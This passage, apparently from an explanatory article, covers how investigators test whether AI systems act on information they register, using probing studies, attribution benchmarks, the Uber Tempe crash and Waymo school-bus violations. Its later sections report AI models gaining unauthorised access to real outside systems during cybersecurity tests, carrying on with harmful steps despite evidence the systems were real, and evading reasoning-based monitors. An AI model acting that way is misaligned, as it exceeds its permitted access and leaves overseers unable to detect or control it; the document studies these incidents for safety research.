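|---|---|---|---|---|
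| Structure | The probe doesn't detect the requirement | 230 | 47.8% | 12.5% |
| Binding | The probe detects it, but the model favours a wrong value | 38 | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Deployment | The probe detects it, and the model doesn't favour a wrong value | 197 | 93.4% | 48.6% |
| Ambiguous | No clear result | 222 | 55.4% | 13.3% |

The "deployment" cases are the clearest examples of information that a model represents but doesn't use. The categories predict which omissions are easy to repair, but the sorting and the repair aren't independent, because the second step of the sorting and the repair both name the requirement. Dokme and Heck don't claim that the categories correspond to separate mechanisms.

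"Structure" cases don't prove the model lost the information either. In a separate test, probes recovered 96–99% of values at the point where the user had mentioned them, but only 18–31% just before the search. A probe can also miss information that the model uses. When two values competed, a probe picked the current one only 51–59% of the time, barely above chance. On the items the probe got wrong, three of the larger models still chose correctly 76–82% of the time.

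The study also has direct evidence that an old value can outweigh a new one. Sometimes a user changes a requirement and the model still searches with the old value. Dokme and Heck corrected 17 of 28 such errors (61%) in Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 (39%) in Llama-8B by blocking the model's access to the old mention. Blocking random or unrelated text corrected only 7–11%. In the corrected cases, the model could use the new value once the old one was blocked.

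One tool uses the first probe to add or remove requirements and takes the values from the user's own words. It raised the average share of exactly correct searches across five models from 31.8% to 62.1%. In a replay of recorded searches, it corrected 83% of the "deployment" omissions but only 13% of the "binding" ones.

### Testing the detection methods themselves

To compare detection methods fairly, researchers could train one model to ignore a feature it needs and another to use it, then check which methods can tell the two apart. There seems to be no published study of this kind. The closest studies plant a feature that a model should not use.

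Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one category of images. They then added the same signal to new images to confirm what each model had learned. A model counted as relying on the signal if over 85% of its outputs switched to the matching category, and as normal if under 10% did. The study used these counterfactual pairs as the standard for judging post hoc explanation methods.

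Attribution maps and a method based on human-defined concepts could detect the signal when it was visible and the tester knew what to look for. They did worse with the blur, and no method reliably identified a faulty model when the tester did not know the signal. In an experiment with 200 people, participants who had not been told about the signal could not detect the models' reliance on it with any of the three methods they tried.

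The attribution maps also highlighted the signal in some normal models, which did not depend on it. This error is a false alarm when testing for spurious dependencies, but it would hide a missing dependency, because the tester would see the feature highlighted and assume that the model uses it.

Other papers compare methods for finding different faults. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, trained image classifiers with known weak spots and compared methods for finding them. These weak spots are groups of images on which a classifier has low accuracy, not ignored features. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) compares ways to find database columns that reveal the answer. One way is to remove a column and rerun the model, which measures reliance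 fairly directly but can underestimate it when another column carries the same information.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues describe a bird classifier that comes closest to a model with a known missing dependency. They assigned the species labels at random, then added a mark or distortion, such as a watermark, to every photograph with one of the two labels. The bird no longer helped to predict the label, so a classifier with over 95% accuracy had to rely almost entirely on the added change. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that adding such a change without randomising the labels would not guarantee this reliance, because the network might use other features instead.

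A correct attribution method should have given nearly all of its score to the altered region, but none did so consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its score on regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Almost a third of its score therefore went to parts of the image that the classifier had little reason to use. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing new attribution methods on models like these before relying on them, which amounts to a positive control. Their image experiments compared only attribution methods, so they don't show how well probing or patching would have worked on the same classifiers.

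## What records of deployed systems show

A record of an accident or traffic violation can prove that a system failed to respond when it should have, but it usually lacks the other half of a counterfactual pair. If a car drives past a school bus with flashing red lights, the record alone can't show whether the lights had no influence or too little, as with LMDrive's red-light violation. Pias and colleagues had both halves for their intensive-care models because they edited the patient records themselves.

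Without a comparison run, investigators have to choose between several explanations using logs and design documents:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The system didn't sense the feature | The sensor data contain no trace of it |
| The system misclassified it | The log has the wrong label |
| The system recognised it but didn't act on it | The log has the right label, but the planned action doesn't fit |
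| The design never provided for it | The software has no rule or training for this case |

A tester who edits the whole scene would see the same unchanged output in all four cases, but each case needs a different repair. For example, better sensors won't help a car that detects the bus but doesn't stop for it.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

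| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
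| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The log rules out the first explanation, because the car detected her from about 107 metres away. By a rough calculation, it needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits. It still had about 50 metres when the software first labelled her a bicycle.

The software misclassified the pedestrian, and its design made the error worse. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, so it never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

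The design also barely accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assigned them no destination, though it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. NTSB gives this gap as a reason the software never labelled her a pedestrian. But the rule NTSB describes concerns the predicted path of someone already labelled a pedestrian, so it is unclear whether the software would have labelled her correctly at a crosswalk.

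In the last 1.2 seconds, the software recognised an imminent collision but didn't brake hard. It first waited one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. By then even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the crash, so it planned only a gradual slowdown. Three of the four explanations therefore apply to this one death. The NTSB named another probable cause, the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

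The car slowed slightly between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact for a planned right turn. Without the log, even a detailed account of the car's motion could wrongly suggest a weak response to the pedestrian.

### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed such buses. The Austin school district reported 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, in a letter published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The total had reached 20 by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

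Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The company explained in its NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that its cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then moved off too early. The software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While waiting, it sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path.

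If that account is right, the cars recognised the bus, but another rule outweighed the signals. Waymo supports this account by comparing software versions. The rule was older, but the behaviour appeared only after an August release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. If so, a test for the fault has to continue until the bus turns off its lights, because a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would miss the fault.

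Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. Five of Austin's first 19 school bus violations came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, but that can't explain violations after 17 November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

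The fix didn't end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. Waymo finished installing it about three months into the school year, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year later. Most violations could therefore have come after the fix even if it had halved the weekly rate. Bot Mutiny, a site that reports on AI failures, notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the regulator treats the total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. The query also doesn't mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

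A later violation may have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's system prompted a remote human assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary and does not state a probable cause.

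The car's software was apparently unsure about the bus's signals, and a human assistant gave it the wrong answer, so the car didn't simply ignore the bus. A fix that stopped cars from taking into account whether they were blocking the bus could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this violation. The record doesn't show how much weight the software gave the assistant's answer compared with its own assessment of the stop arms.

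### Models that treated real systems as simulated

Anthropic could test its explanations more freely when it assessed four incidents in September 2026. During cybersecurity tests, its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to act as they did because they believed the outside systems were simulated, a conclusion it based on their written reasoning. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly, and that it should not have inferred their beliefs from their statements alone.

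The researchers first checked whether Claude Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence of a real system. They showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. An inability to recognise the evidence therefore doesn't explain the failure.

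They then edited the transcript shortly before a harmful step and ran the model again from that point. They added signs that the system was real to some versions and signs that it was simulated to others. The model should act differently in the two cases, because an attack that is acceptable in a simulation is not acceptable against a real company. Adding signs of reality increased how often the model said the system might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But the model went ahead with the harmful step in about 45% of runs whether they added signs of reality, signs of simulation, or neither.

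The evidence changed the model's statements much more than its actions, as with the driving model that described a stopped car and still planned to hit it. The evidence may still have had a small effect on the first model's actions. When a line in the output stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, that model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

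Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had already recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. The researchers varied both features:

| Information added to the transcript | Runs in which the model continued to interact with the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record suggesting an established company | 67% |
| A notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
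| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

The notice and the note show that the model could respond to a lack of permission. The company record is weaker evidence of whether the model considered signs that something was real, because the record only confirmed what the model had already acknowledged. Making the company look fictional would have been a stronger test.

One limit of these experiments is that the edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. When the researchers reminded Claude Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to use, it stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last in the transcript, but in only 40% if three of the model's turns followed it. The researchers also used language models to classify many results, so they trust the differences between conditions more than the exact percentages.

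### Replaying an incident with one change

Replaying an incident turns an observation into a test if the investigator can control the input:

1. Run the original input several times to find out how often the failure recurs.
2. Change one feature and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the altered input as many times and compare the results.

The first step matters because the recorded outcome may have been unusual. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and in none when the name was fictional. The real name seemed to affect the model, but far too weakly, and the original record made the response look much more reliable than it was.

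The researchers also inserted a statement into the model's reasoning. The model backed off in every run with a statement that the situation was real, in 14% of runs with a neutral statement, and in no runs with a statement that the internet was simulated. The neutral statement is a control, like the paraphrases in the medical experiments.

Two companies replayed the Tempe crash, but neither ran Uber's original software with only one feature of the scene changed. Volvo, which made the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which had been switched off during the test drive. Volvo varied the pedestrian's speed and angle across 20 simulations. The system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. This suggests that the crash was avoidable, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

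Uber reran the scene with software from September 2018. That version would have labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. By the time Uber resumed road tests that December, it had changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allow for crossings away from a crosswalk, and stop delaying emergency braking. With several changes made, a successful rerun doesn't show which one would have prevented the crash.

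Replays with single changes could answer more specific questions:

| Change to the replay | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian in Tempe | Whether she affected the car's path before the last moments |
| Add a crosswalk where she crossed | Whether the software responded to her only at crosswalks |
| Keep her label constant | Whether the changing labels prevented a correct prediction |
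| Change the remote assistant's answer to "Yes" | Whether that answer made the Waymo car drive on |
| Turn off the bus's lights and retract its stop arms | Whether the signals affected how long the car waited |

Adding a crosswalk is an answer-preserving edit, because a car should brake for a pedestrian whether or not there is a crosswalk. If the old software braked only when the crosswalk was present, it would be relying spuriously on the crosswalk, which could explain why it failed to respond to the pedestrian. Removing the pedestrian changes the correct action, and directly tests whether the software fails to take her into account.

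Outsiders usually can't run these tests because they don't have the exact software and sensor data. Anthropic published one of the transcripts and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate the incidents. Even a well-controlled replay covers only one scene, so estimating how often a system fails requires many scenes, such as the simulated hazards used to test driving models.

### Which failures enter the record

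Failures that cause no harm are easy to miss. NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo and school buses because of media reports, as it states in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By contrast, when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company had to file a crash report with NHTSA. If a car passes a bus without hitting anyone, the regulator may never learn of it unless somebody films it. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record passing vehicles, and a district without them would probably count fewer violations.

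Records of failures also leave out the occasions when the system responded correctly. According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, but we can't put an upper limit on the violation rate without knowing how many buses its cars encountered. A car can also commit a violation without being cited.

The same problem affects comparisons with people. Waymo said in December 2025, according to Axios, that its fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, so human drivers break this rule too. Comparing the two would require violations per encounter for both, counted in the same way.

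Even a company with complete logs can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious. It also tested its monitors on the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated.
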